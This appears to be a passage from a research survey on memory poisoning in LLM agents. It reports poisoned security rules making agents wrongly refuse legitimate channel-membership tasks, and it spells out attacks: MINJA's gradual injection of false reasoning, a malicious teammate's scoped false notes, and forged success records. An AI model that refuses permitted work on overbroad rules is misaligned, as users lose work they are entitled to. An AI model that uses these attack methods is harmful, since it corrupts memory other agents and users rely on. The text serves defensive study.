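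Two other results suggest that ordinary generalization from a skewed sample is part of the cause. When the researchers mixed planted cases with normal ones, the attack had little effect if the share of planted cases was low, and it was strongest when the agent reviewed only planted cases. The attack also misled agents that saw the cases but never wrote a rule, with success rates of 47.1% in mathematics, 34.3% in medicine and 64.9% in tool use. These agents may simply have copied the examples. Loss aversion could still contribute, since the cases they saw also included the disasters.

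A model that audited inputs and memories for harmful or false content cut the success rates of four competing attacks in mathematics to below 15%, but it cut this attack's rate only from 59.1% to 40.3%. Two defenses aimed at the rule did better. Making the agent look up a wider range of cases before writing a rule lowered the rate to 37.4%, and having independent agents debate the lesson lowered it to 28.9%. The wider search counters the attack more directly, because the planted method fails in ordinary cases.

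The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) discusses another safeguard, requiring an agent to cite specific episodes for each lesson. For example, the agent might have to cite three failures before recording that a service is unreliable. This should catch lessons with no basis, but it would not stop an attacker who has already supplied ten supporting cases.

### A defense that learned to refuse

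The disasters in those cases were invented, but the chat-workspace example can arise without any invention, and researchers have produced it in a system designed to protect agents. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns successful attacks into security rules without retraining the model. After each task, a judge model reads the full log and decides whether the agent did harm. If so, another model writes one or more rules, each with a scope, warning signs and a response. An organizer then places each rule in a tree, where it may merge related rules or write a more general one above them. For later tasks, the system adds the three most relevant rules, along with the general rules that cover them, to the agent's instructions.

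On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool-using agents encounter hidden instructions, the defense cut the attack success rate from 49.0% to 0.42%. But the system learns only from harmful episodes, so when it writes a rule about adding people to channels, it has no record of the many times this was fine.

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, exploited this gap. They hid an instruction in content that an agent would read in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace. The agent, which ran on a Nemotron model, followed the instruction and added an outsider to a private channel. The judge correctly marked the episode as harmful, and the defense wrote a rule from it. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agent five legitimate tasks that involved inviting people or adding them to channels.

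Over ten runs, the agent completed 50 of 50 such tasks with the ordinary defense and 18 of 50 after the one poisoned episode. Every poisoned run included at least one wrong refusal. The ordinary defense had also learned from an injection attack, though not one about membership, so having a security rule doesn't by itself explain the difference. In a second batch of ten poisoned runs, the agent completed 52% of the tasks, compared with 36% in the first. The model service's results varied even at its most deterministic setting, and the confidence intervals for the two batches overlap.

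The agent still completed every unrelated task, and the original attack failed in all 60 attempts. An operator who monitored only attacks and general performance would have concluded that the defense worked perfectly. More poisoned episodes did not broaden the rule further. As the system processed harmless tasks, success on the legitimate requests recovered to about 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

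The attack needs an agent that first falls for the hidden instruction. Of five models tested, Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b usually did. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each resisted all 16 attempts, eight in Slack and eight in a banking setting. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted all 16 attempts in a separate banking test. Those three models produced no harmful episode for the defense to learn from. This substantially limits the attack, but a shared store may still be exposed if one agent is susceptible, because that agent could generate the rule and the others would then read it.

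Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct attacks, and all of them failed:

- They tried to get the attacker's own instructions copied into a stored rule, but the rule-writing model summarized the episode as a defense instead.
- They added extra memories to crowd out a useful rule. Retrieval depends on relevance, so the rule still ranked highly.
- They supplied related rules in the hope that the organizer would combine them into an unsafe one, and it kept or strengthened the protection.
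- They planted forged records of harmful actions in tool output. The judge was fooled in none of ten cases, because it relied on what the agent had actually done.
- They split a harmful action into innocent-looking steps, and the judge recognized the combined harm in all three cases.

These are small tests of one system, but the judge's resistance to forged records suggests that an attacker has to cause a real harmful event to get a rule written. The successful attack caused such an event, and the defense then produced an overbroad rule on its own.

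### The same error without an attacker

The defense can also overgeneralize from a false alarm. Noor and Jiang found that the judge sometimes marked legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague to a channel or summarizing a restricted channel for an authorized user. The defense learns from these episodes as it does from real attacks, so it can produce a rule against a legitimate action. They did not measure how often this happens.

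Le and colleagues gave 14 rules that the defense had learned from 11 harmful episodes to an agent working on the harmless tasks of AgentHarm, a benchmark of agent misuse. The agent's refusals rose from 0% to 5.1%, and its score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%. When the defense kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell to 63.1%. Some of those tasks had a legitimate goal but involved a suspicious step, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked them as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks.

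Those losses are small on average, but an agent can lose one ability completely and still have a small average loss. Noor and Jiang's poisoned agent performed perfectly on the four tasks outside the rule's subject. If a benchmark had 96 such tasks and four about membership, an agent that refused only the membership tasks would lose just four points.

Agents can also misjudge what happened. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined agents that write a critique of themselves after each failure and read it before the next attempt. In 16 of the 50 household-simulation tasks that required at least one critique, the agents kept writing nearly the same critique. None of the 121 critiques from those 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. One agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine but wrote 14 critiques about a tomato and a microwave, although each attempt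 began with the correct instructions.

The lessons caused clear harm in only two of the 16 tasks. The agent solved those two in seven and eight attempts with memory, but in one attempt each without it. It failed the other 14 with or without memory. These agents used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and the newer GPT-4o mini always named the right object. The paper suggests that the agents may have invented explanations because they learned only whether they had passed or failed. When a program extracted the failed actions from the log and gave them to the model, 86% of critiques named the right object. Better diagnosis helps with this error, but it would not have helped the Slack agent, whose defense had diagnosed the episode correctly.

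### Showing the defense what to allow

Noor and Jiang tested two ways to keep rules from becoming too broad. In the first, they gave the model that writes the rule both the harmful case and a similar harmless one, such as a user directly asking the agent to add a colleague. They took the idea from *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a memory built around such pairs.

The second repair tests each new rule before the store accepts it. One check flags rules that forbid adding, inviting or granting access regardless of who made the request. For the other, a model generates eight legitimate requests of the kind the rule might block, with new names and channels, and a model then judges whether the rule would block them. If a rule fails either check, the system rewrites it up to twice, and a new version must pass both checks and still detect the original attack. If no version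 does both, the system keeps the narrowest one that still detects the attack.

| Condition | Legitimate tasks completed, Nemotron | Legitimate tasks completed, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned defense | 52% | 44% |
| With a paired harmless case | 82% | 72% |
| With the test on generated requests | 88% | 60% |
| Defense without the poisoned episode | 100% | 100% |

The Nemotron figures are shares of 50 attempts. The paper restricts the gpt-oss figures to two tasks that the model reliably solves without poisoning, but ten runs of two tasks can't produce a rate of 44%, so the denominator is unclear. The hidden instruction failed in all 60 attempts in each poisoned condition, for both models.

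Neither repair is clearly better, since their confidence intervals overlap for Nemotron and their order reverses for gpt-oss. The test on generated requests doesn't require anyone to choose the harmless example by hand, and it covers more variants. With it, Nemotron added several people at once in eight of ten runs, compared with three of ten when the defense had seen only one harmless case. However, the test's first check is designed around membership and access, so it might do less well with rules about other actions.

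Rules that stayed too broad explain only part of the remaining loss. In the ten Nemotron runs with the test, 15 proposed rules were already narrow enough, nine became narrow after rewriting, and one stayed broad. Five of the ten runs still contained a wrong refusal. The one broad rule can account for only one of those runs, so in at least four the agent refused a legitimate request even though every rule had passed as narrow. Noor and Jiang observed that some rules included the correct exception for requests from the user, but the agent refused anyway because the request resembled the attack.

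This is the reading error that Liang and colleagues defined, and checking a rule's wording can't detect it. The system would have to give the rule to the agent that will use it and test whether the agent still carries out ordinary requests. Even that test would be incomplete, since agents that share a rule may interpret it differently.

### Membrane and direct tampering

Membrane is a separate guard that decides whether a request may reach the protected model. Each entry in its memory describes an attack strategy, the conditions for blocking a request, and the conditions for allowing a harmless request that looks similar. For example, an entry about requests for weapon designs disguised as fiction also allows discussion of safety measures. The guard learns from pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and it treats blocking the harmless one as an error to correct.

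Choi and colleagues tested how much the pairs matter by removing them from the learning process. Without them, the guard refused 15.3% of harmless requests on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, up from 3.5%. On AgentHarm, it refused 26.2%, up from 6.3%. The guard also let slightly more attacks through on both benchmarks.

Pairs don't eliminate the drift toward refusal. When Membrane kept learning during streams of unfamiliar attacks, it stopped more attacks, but wrong refusals increased in 11 of 12 streams. In the worst case, the rate rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. The guard's overall balance still improved in that stream, and a memory that was too permissive may need to become stricter.

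The researchers also poisoned Membrane with entries that labeled harmless requests as unsafe. One attacker could influence only the feedback the guard learned from, while the other could write entries directly into the store. The table gives the share of harmless HarmBench requests that the guard refused, which was 10.8% without poisoning.

| Route of the false entries | 10% poisoning | 20% poisoning |
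|---|---|---|
| Through the learning process | 10.8% | 15.4% |
| Written directly to the store | 22.1% | 32.1% |
| Written directly, with unvetted entries given a tenth of the weight | 10.0% | 10.8% |

In the opposite test, the attackers planted entries that labeled harmful requests as safe. The attack success rate never exceeded 2.5%, compared with 2.1% without poisoning. Like the self-evolving defense, Membrane was therefore much easier to push into refusing harmless requests than into accepting harmful ones.

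The reduced weight works because Membrane ranks entries by their relevance multiplied by their weight. At a tenth of the usual weight, the planted entries were never retrieved. The method depends on a reliable record of where each entry came from, and it could also keep a correct but not yet vetted warning from being retrieved. It would do little against Noor and Jiang's attack, in which the defense itself wrote the rule from a real event.

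## How a false lesson is planted by an ordinary participant

Someone who can't open the shared store can still get a false lesson into it by taking part in the work that the store records. Suppose one of the five agents that maintain the sales database is malicious. It copies the rows one at a time, finishes the job correctly, and falsely claims in its report that bulk export silently drops records. Because the job succeeded, the system files the whole report, including the false claim, as a good example.

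### From database access to ordinary queries

Early attacks on agent memory needed much more access than an ordinary participant has. *AgentPoison* (2024) assumes an attacker who can write records directly into the memory and insert a trigger phrase into later requests. The attacker tunes the phrase so that any request containing it retrieves the planted records. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), 81.2% of attempts retrieved a planted record and 62.6% succeeded from start to finish, with fewer than 0.1% of the entries poisoned. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, report at least 80% success for the same attack, which matches the retrieval figure. They also warn that success rates in this field have different denominators and are not directly comparable.

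A year later, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user could poison an agent's memory. The attack, MINJA, targets agents that keep one memory for all users and reuse similar past requests and the reasoning that followed them as examples. For example, the attacker might want a hospital agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data.

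The attacker first asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false explanation that A's records have moved to patient B's file. The agent reasons accordingly, and the system stores the question and that reasoning as an entry in memory. The attacker then asks similar questions, each with less of the explanation. The agent keeps retrieving its earlier entries and repeating their reasoning, until the explanation is no longer needed. The last entries pair a normal question with false reasoning that the agent itself wrote. When another user asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these entries and uses B's file instead of A's.

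On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the false reasoning, and so did 76.8% of later test questions about the victim. But the memories started empty or with only four records. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested the hospital attack with and without legitimate records already in memory. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama 3.1 8B. With six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, those rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. They rose to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three.

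Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison. Their evidence is thin because it comes from one pair of patients. The two records about the targeted patient may also have mattered more than the size of the store. When Dong and colleagues earlier increased the number of legitimate requests unrelated to the victim from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital dataset, but it stayed above 80% on another and above 96% in online shopping. A large store therefore probably protects subjects on which it has many legitimate records, but it may have no correct lessons to counter a false one about a new tool.

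Neither group found a reliable filter. Dong and colleagues' detection prompt, written for the hospital attack, caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on one hospital dataset but none of 135 in the shopping test. A general prompt caught 53 of the shopping queries, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless hospital queries. Sunil and colleagues had a model rate how trustworthy each new record was. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records with a perfect score, 54 of them poisoned.

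### The routes into memory

MINJA's attacker has to be a user of the agent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) considers an outsider who can only place text where an agent will read it, such as a web page or an email. It identifies four channels by which this text can enter memory. The text may tell the agent to save something. The agent may judge the text useful and save it because it has standing instructions to save useful information. It may summarize a long session that includes the text into memory. Or it may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure that contains a step the attacker introduced.

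Dash and colleagues tested six attacks through these channels on two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model gpt-oss-120b. They measured how often the false instruction reached memory and, when it did, how often the agent followed it in a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives the attack's overall success rate.

| Attack | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, stored and followed | Hermes, stored | Hermes, stored and followed |
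|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Command that takes effect when the user says yes | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Repetition, so that a summary keeps the claim | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| False fact presented as ordinary information | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| Forged record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a task that becomes a procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

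Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw and puts its memory into the prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. The features that help Hermes learn from experience also make it easier to poison. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) poisoned all five memory systems they tested, but the effects on later behavior were very different.

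A forged success record, which *MemoryGraft* (2025) also studied, is harder to filter than a command because it looks like an ordinary work log. The best of four filters built to detect hidden instructions caught 84.4% of attacks with recognizable patterns, such as commands, but only 42.5% of those that resembled legitimate content.

A planted memory also has to fit the later task. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts through their deployed interfaces. In a separate test of how planted memories changed models' responses, the full attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases, depending on the model, when the later request was close to the memory's subject, but in at most 1% when it was on a distant subject.

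### A malicious member that solves the task

Dash and colleagues exclude memories shared by several users, but in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang study a memory shared by three copies of a language model, one of them malicious. The team answers multiple-choice questions by debating for two rounds and then voting. If its answer is correct, the system stores the full transcript. Before each new question, the system shows all three agents the three most similar transcripts and tells them that the team kept these because it had reached a verified success.

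Each run has ten ordinary questions followed by a target question. The attacker knows the target in advance and has a wrong answer to promote, but it doesn't know the correct answer. It can't edit the store or other agents' messages. It picks the three earlier questions that most resemble the target, helps the team answer them correctly, and adds a false note to its own contributions.

The note has three parts. A signature describes the target question, a correction presents a false claim as newer than earlier guidance, and a scope line limits the correction to questions that match the signature. Because of the scope line, the other agents have no reason to apply the note to the current question. They answer that question correctly, and the system stores the transcript. When the target question arrives, the attacker points out that it matches the note.

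Ahn and Chang used 100 target questions from each of three benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which requires multi-step reasoning; TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; and MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams. They count an attack as successful if the team gives the chosen wrong answer to a question it answered correctly without an attack. On MMLU-Pro, the team running gpt-5.4-nano answered 83 questions correctly without an attack. When those questions were attacked, a poisoned transcript entered the store in 82 runs and was retrieved for the target question in 71, and the team gave the chosen wrong answer in 27, a success rate of 32.5%.

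Each rate in the table is a share of the runs that passed the previous stage. G-Memory is an existing memory design that also learns from failures, extracts general insights, and shows agents only one past transcript.

| Memory and benchmark | Stored | Retrieved | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, MMLU-Pro | 98.8% | 86.6% | 38.0% |
| Basic, TruthfulQA | 100% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| Basic, MedMCQA | 98.5% | 100% | 80.3% |
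| G-Memory, MMLU-Pro | 95.1% | 55.8% | 41.9% |
| G-Memory, TruthfulQA | 98.7% | 51.3% | 67.5% |
| G-Memory, MedMCQA | 94.7% | 58.3% | 71.4% |

Storing only successes hardly hindered the attacker, because the attacker's plan included a correct answer. G-Memory helped mainly because it retrieved a poisoned transcript in only about half of the runs.

Retrieval rates in the basic memory are high largely because it is small. With ten earlier questions and three retrieved transcripts, an attacker who picked three questions at random would have a 70.8% chance of including one of the three closest matches. Choosing by topic raised this to 96.0%. In a store with thousands of transcripts, the poisoned ones would compete with more transcripts for retrieval, as they did in the hospital experiments. The attacker would also rarely know the exact wording of a future task.

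### Why a record persuades better than a teammate

To test whether the memory mattered, Ahn and Chang also had the attacker make the same claim directly in the debate on the target question, with no poisoned transcript in the store. In another condition, they left the poisoned transcripts in the store but replaced the attacker with an honest agent before the target question. The table shows the attack success rates.

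| Memory and benchmark | Claim made directly | Record without the attacker | Record and attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, MMLU-Pro | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% |
| Basic, TruthfulQA | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% |
| Basic, MedMCQA | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% |
| G-Memory, MMLU-Pro | 2.5% | 9.9% | 22.2% |
| G-Memory, TruthfulQA | 25.3% | 13.9% | 34.2% |
| G-Memory, MedMCQA | 10.5% | 18.4% | 39.5% |

With the basic memory, the record alone misled the team several times as often as an attacker arguing with it directly. Ahn and Chang's explanation is that later agents trust the whole transcript when its final answer is correct, even though a correct answer doesn't confirm the rest. In one example, an agent calculated the correct net price, $4,210.78, and then chose $4,738.42 because the stored note matched the question.

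Credibility is probably only part of the explanation. The stored note reaches the other agents before they form an opinion, possibly in several transcripts at once, while the direct claim reaches them in the second round, after they have answered on their own. In a separate analysis of Gemma 4 31B, honest agents shown the poisoned memory gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.61 in the first round, compared with 0.03 in the second round when they saw only the direct claim. A cleaner test would show agents the same transcripts at the same time but label some of them as unverified.

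The scope line also made the lie more convincing. With the correction alone, the attack succeeded on 55.2% of MedMCQA questions. The signature raised this to 62.7%. The scope line raised it to 79.1%, perhaps because agents accept a narrow exception more easily than a general rule that contradicts what they know. The check for overbroad rules that Noor and Jiang tested would help little here, because the false note is already narrow.

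### When agents can check the claim

Once the basic memory had retrieved a poisoned transcript, the team followed it in 38.0% of runs on MMLU-Pro and in more than 80% on the other two benchmarks. Ahn and Chang's explanation for the lower rate on MMLU-Pro is that agents can work out many of its answers themselves and notice the conflict with the transcript. Questions about medical facts or the origins of quotations depend on whether the agent remembers the answer. TruthfulQA also had only two options per question, so any error counted as a success for the attacker.

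However, a model that can work out the answer can still be misled. Gemma answered 82% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly without an attack, about the same as gpt-5.4-nano, but the attack succeeded against it 87.8% of the time. Gemma ran with its extended reasoning switched off, which may have contributed, though Ahn and Chang did not test this. Gemma was also harder to persuade with direct claims, which succeeded at most 7.6% of the time, so a model's resistance to a lying teammate doesn't reliably predict its resistance to a poisoned record.

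In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) found a similar pattern among agents that use public write-ups to look for security flaws. The researchers planted write-ups with false claims, such as that a protection made a real flaw impossible to exploit. The agents tended to reject claims that the source code in front of them contradicted. When the code didn't settle a claim, the result depended on what the model already knew. The agents rejected false claims about three famous vulnerabilities but accepted those about seven of eight vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training.

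Park and colleagues propose three levels of claims: those an agent can check in the available files, those it can judge from its own knowledge, and those that depend on how software behaves when it runs. They assigned the levels partly from which claims the agents accepted, so the close fit between level and acceptance is not independent evidence. Their test of a defense is more informative. When they told agents to separate what they could verify from what they couldn't, acceptance fell from 100% to about zero on five challenges. This worked because the agents could rely on source code instead.

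### What an auditor catches

Ahn and Chang also had a stronger model, gpt-5.4-mini, score four transcripts for suspicious behavior, one for each of the three planting questions and one for the target question. They counted an attack as successful only if the team gave the wrong answer and the stronger model flagged none of the transcripts.

| Benchmark | Basic memory, before → after audit | G-Memory, before → after audit |
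|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 32.5% → 15.7% | 22.2% → 7.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.5% → 45.8% | 34.2% → 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 79.1% → 67.2% | 39.5% → 27.6% |

These figures overstate how well the auditor keeps false notes out of the store, because many flags came from the target question, after the team had already read the note. With the basic memory, the auditor flagged a planting transcript in 27.7% of MMLU-Pro runs, 33.7% of TruthfulQA runs and only 3.0% of MedMCQA runs. Like the agents, it had difficulty with the medical claim because nothing in the transcript showed that the claim was false. Ahn and Chang tested the auditor only on attacked runs, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

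### From wrong answers to prohibitions

Ahn and Chang planted wrong answers rather than prohibitions. The same route into the store should work for prohibitions, because the system keeps the whole transcript of a successful task, including anything the attacker adds, but the success rates may differ. Agents can't work out by reasoning whether bulk export drops records. They would have to run it, which the false note discourages, so the success rate for such a prohibition may be closer to that of the medical claims than to that of the arithmetic. But Ahn and Chang wrote each note for a single known question. To be useful to an attacker, a prohibition has to come up in many different tasks, so it would lose some of the narrowness that made the notes convincing.

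No published experiment seems to have planted matching recommendations and prohibitions in a team's shared memory and compared the results, so the nearest evidence is indirect. MINJA's false explanations typically pair a claim that the victim's data is missing or harmful with a redirection to other data, so its success rates measure the negative claim and the recommendation together. Park and colleagues compared models on nine challenges where no other document contradicted the planted false write-up. The write-up led agents to dismiss a real flaw in four challenges and misdirected them in some other way in the other five. Every model accepted every false claim it was tested on, so the results can't show whether agents accept one kind more readily than the other.

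Choi and colleagues planted false prohibitions and false permissions in the memory of Membrane, their safety guard, which was easier to push into wrong refusals than into accepting attacks. This may be evidence that prohibitions are easier to plant than permissions, but part of the rise in refusals may come from disturbing the memory in any way. At 20% poisoning through the learning process, entries that labeled harmful requests as safe also raised wrong refusals, from 5.0% to 9.2%. A guard built to refuse harmful requests may also react differently from a team choosing a tool. A direct test could reuse Ahn and Chang's design with a choice between two working tools, planting a note against one tool in half of the runs and a note in favor of the other tool in the rest.

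## How repetition makes a false lesson look confirmed

Once a false lesson is in the store, honest agents can make it look much better supported than it is. One agent writes the claim, a second reads it and repeats it in its own report, and a third finds two notes that agree. If the store counts each note as separate evidence, the claim's apparent support grows although no agent has tested it again. This happens whether an insider planted the first note or an agent made an honest mistake.

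### One observation, five witnesses

In the sales-database example, suppose each of the four agents that read the false note repeats in its own report that bulk export fails. The store then holds five notes by five authors, all of which come from one timeout during a server restart.

Suppose a failure note is four times as likely to appear if the export is really broken as if it works, and a reader starts with even odds. One note moves the odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Five independent notes would move them to 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 to 1, or more than 99.9%. But four of the five agents would have repeated the first note whether or not it was true, so their notes add no evidence and the probability is still 80%.

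Suppose a sixth agent that has not read the store runs the export while the server is up and reports that it worked. A majority vote counts five notes against one and keeps the prohibition. Counting independent sources instead treats notes from the same observation as one source, which leaves one source on each side and the question open. This second method describes the evidence correctly, but it requires a record of who copied whom. A store that admits only reports with two independent sources would keep out the true report along with the false one.

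### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well different admission rules handle this problem. In the main part of its Correlated Promotion Benchmark, six agents work for six rounds around a shared store that logs every write and retrieval. The researchers invented all the facts, so they know which ones are true and which sources are copies. In one scenario, one agent reads that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another reads that it appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent receives a register document that confirms Kyle's appointment.

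In each round, the agents read their own sources and the store, then propose one-sentence claims with citations. The admission rule can admit a claim, require more evidence, keep the claim private or abstain, and the team sees only admitted claims. At the end, a separate reader answers a question using only the store. Li and colleagues ran each rule 100 times with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5.

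In 553 cases, the reader found one false belief in the store and no competing true one. It gave the false answer 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Its instructions described the memory as vetted and told it to use nothing else, so it had little choice. When the rule had admitted no claims, the reader answered "unknown". Only the admission rule protects an agent that relies on the store this completely.

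A competing true belief made false answers much less common. In 160 cases with one false and one true belief, the reader gave only the false answer 15% of the time and named both values in another 29%. With three or more false beliefs beside a true one, the share of false answers rose to 42%, though there were only 24 such cases.

### What each admission rule lets through

The table gives the range across the four models. The first two columns of figures are shares of the false and true claims that agents proposed under each rule. The last two are shares of runs, with correct answers counted only in scenarios that contained a true value.

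| Admission rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Reader gave the false answer | Reader gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority of cited sources | 10.8–100% | 10.0–96.4% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Language-model judge | 32.5–100% | 32.3–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Two independent sources | 11.9–30.6% | 5.1–12.7% | 11–18% | 17% |
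| Authoritative source type | 12.0–16.1% | 13.3–48.1% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

Rejecting most copies of a false claim achieves little if one gets through. With Llama, the majority rule rejected 89% of false claims, most of which were restatements without a citation. But the reader still consulted a store containing a false belief almost as often as when every claim was admitted.

The rule requiring two independent sources rejected true claims more often than false ones. It merges sources with nearly identical wording, then counts those that remain. In the 60 basic runs it admitted no claims with any of the models, although some of those runs gave a second agent independent evidence for the same fact. This is probably because the rule counts only the sources cited for each claim. If two agents propose the same fact separately and each cites its own source, neither claim has two sources. A store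 that pooled citations across agents might do better, so the result partly reflects how the benchmark presents evidence.

The rule also depends on wording. It stopped every word-for-word copy of a false claim, but when the second source restated the claim in other words, the reader gave the false answer in 68% of runs. Agents reword what they read all the time, so this weakness would matter in practice.

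The rule based on source type did best overall. It admits a claim if a recent source labeled as authoritative, such as a register document, supports it and nothing contradicts it. All the false claims it admitted came from the ten runs per model in which a false source carried an authoritative label. In those runs, the reader gave the false answer 70% of the time. The overall figure of 6% to 9% is low because the benchmark rarely mislabels a source, and it would rise in a store where an attacker can choose the label. The rule also failed completely in scenarios where the true facts had no authoritative source.

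Li and colleagues then supplied the independence rule with perfect information about which sources were copies. It rejected every copy, reworded or not, whether the claim was true or false. But when a second source independently supported a claim, the rule admitted false claims in 95% of runs and true claims in 90%. Copy detection can't prevent this kind of error, because independent sources can both be wrong.

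Better rules are probably possible. The benchmark also includes 400 fixed test cases built from public fact-checking and citation data. On these cases, two simple trained classifiers matched the intended decision about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best hand-written rule. But the intended decisions came from a formula rather than from observed harm, so the classifiers may have learned the formula more than how to judge evidence.

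### How much harm the repetition does

Li and colleagues tested the loop by stopping the agents from reading the shared store while still adding everything they proposed to it. With Claude Opus 5, claims per run fell from 8.3 to 2.2, so about three quarters of the claims had depended on the agents reading one another. Yet false claims per run stayed at 0.5, and the reader's rate of false answers fell only from 27% to 23%.

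In this setting, repetition mostly added agreement to errors that the agents' sources had already supplied. This is expected when the store admits everything, because the first copy needs no support to get in. Repetition should matter more under a rule that counts support, but the researchers did not test this, so the claim still rests on the arithmetic alone.

Asking agents to declare what they copied is not a reliable fix. When instructed to name any shared belief that a claim relied on, Claude named one for 189 claims over 60 runs, while Qwen never did.

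### Mem0 and A-MemGuard

Mem0, a memory layer that merges duplicates when it saves something, can remove repeated copies of a false claim, but it leaves the original error in place. In the benchmark, it merged 67% of the claims admitted with Gemma and 86% with Llama, mostly by combining false claims with false beliefs already in the store. When the rule admitted everything, the store still contained a false belief about as often as without Mem0, and the reader gave more false answers with Qwen and fewer with Llama.

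Its effect on deliberate attacks is also inconsistent. In *MemSecBench* (2026), Mem0 lowered the end-to-end success rate of attacks on the agent program OpenClaw by 4.2 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model. But with the agent program Hermes and the model MiniMax-M3, it raised the rate from 34.8% to 48.7%.

The system in *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead retrieves several related memories, has a model reason separately from each one, and flags those that lead to a different conclusion from the rest. It stores the failures it detects as lessons and consults them before later actions. *A-MemGuard* reports that this cuts attack success rates by over 95% with little loss of normal performance.

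When Li and colleagues used its consistency check as an admission rule, the check rejected 18% of false claims with Llama and at most 1% with the other three models. The reader gave false answers about as often as with no rule. With Claude Opus 5, the check rejected about a third of the true claims and none of the false ones.

The two results are compatible because they concern different problems. A-MemGuard was built to find a planted record among honest records on the same subject, where the planted one stands out. In the benchmark, each false claim comes with a supporting source, so the claim is consistent with its evidence. Li and colleagues also applied the check when claims entered the store instead of when an agent retrieved them, and left out the store of lessons.

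Other tests show how much the check depends on the surrounding records. *MAFIA* (2026) ran the official checker on hospital queries that each retrieved four records. The checker flagged records planted by the paper's attack in 72% to 81% of their appearances, but it also flagged harmless records in 41% to 48% of theirs. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, attacked the consensus. Their forged entries cite earlier forgeries as precedent, so that forgeries become the majority and an honest record is the one that deviates. The attacker needs repeated write access, but in a shared store honest agents may repeat the false entries themselves.

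A new lesson poses the opposite problem, because there may be no other record on the subject to compare it with. The version of A-MemGuard adapted for *MemForm* (2026) skips the consensus check when it has only one record to examine. Checking for disagreement therefore does little to catch a false prohibition, since there are no other records to compare it with at first, and later it is compared with its own copies.

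### From private notes to the shared store

Lin and colleagues observe that most defenses for agent memory act at retrieval. Adding a check before storage can help considerably. In *HEAMS* (2026), planted memories influenced 60% of answers across 360 attacks on a memory system with no checks, and 11.4% when a language model screened memories before storage and after retrieval.

Many agents also keep private notes, and an error can stay in one agent's notes for several rounds before it reaches the shared store. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "memory link" for the connection that forms whenever an agent writes an item, retrieves it, promotes it from private to shared memory or reuses another agent's item. A false lesson can travel along these links to an agent that never exchanged a message with the agent that wrote it, so a guard that monitors only messages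 would miss it.

MAPLE-Guard checks items at each of the four steps. It calculates a risk score from eight signals, with an item's origin and transfer history making up 44% of the weight. Past handoffs and promotions raise the score, as do claims that someone has validated the item. Circulation is therefore a reason for caution, whereas a vote would count it as support. The cutoff is strictest for promotion, where an item fails at a score of 0.34, compared with 0.48 for retrieval.

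Keeping track of where a lesson came from matters because the text may not show it. *MemLineage* (2026) notes that an agent's honest summary of poisoned input looks like any other summary.

Xiong and colleagues tested teams of eight agents, three of them attackers, over three rounds. They measured retrieval damage, the share of honest agents' final outputs that had drawn on poisoned memory and failed the task. When agents using a Gemma model chose actions in simulated apps, damage was 0.1% with all four checks and 21.6% with only the retrieval check. In a separate test of long-term memory, removing the promotion check raised damage the most, from 0.9% to 14.5%.

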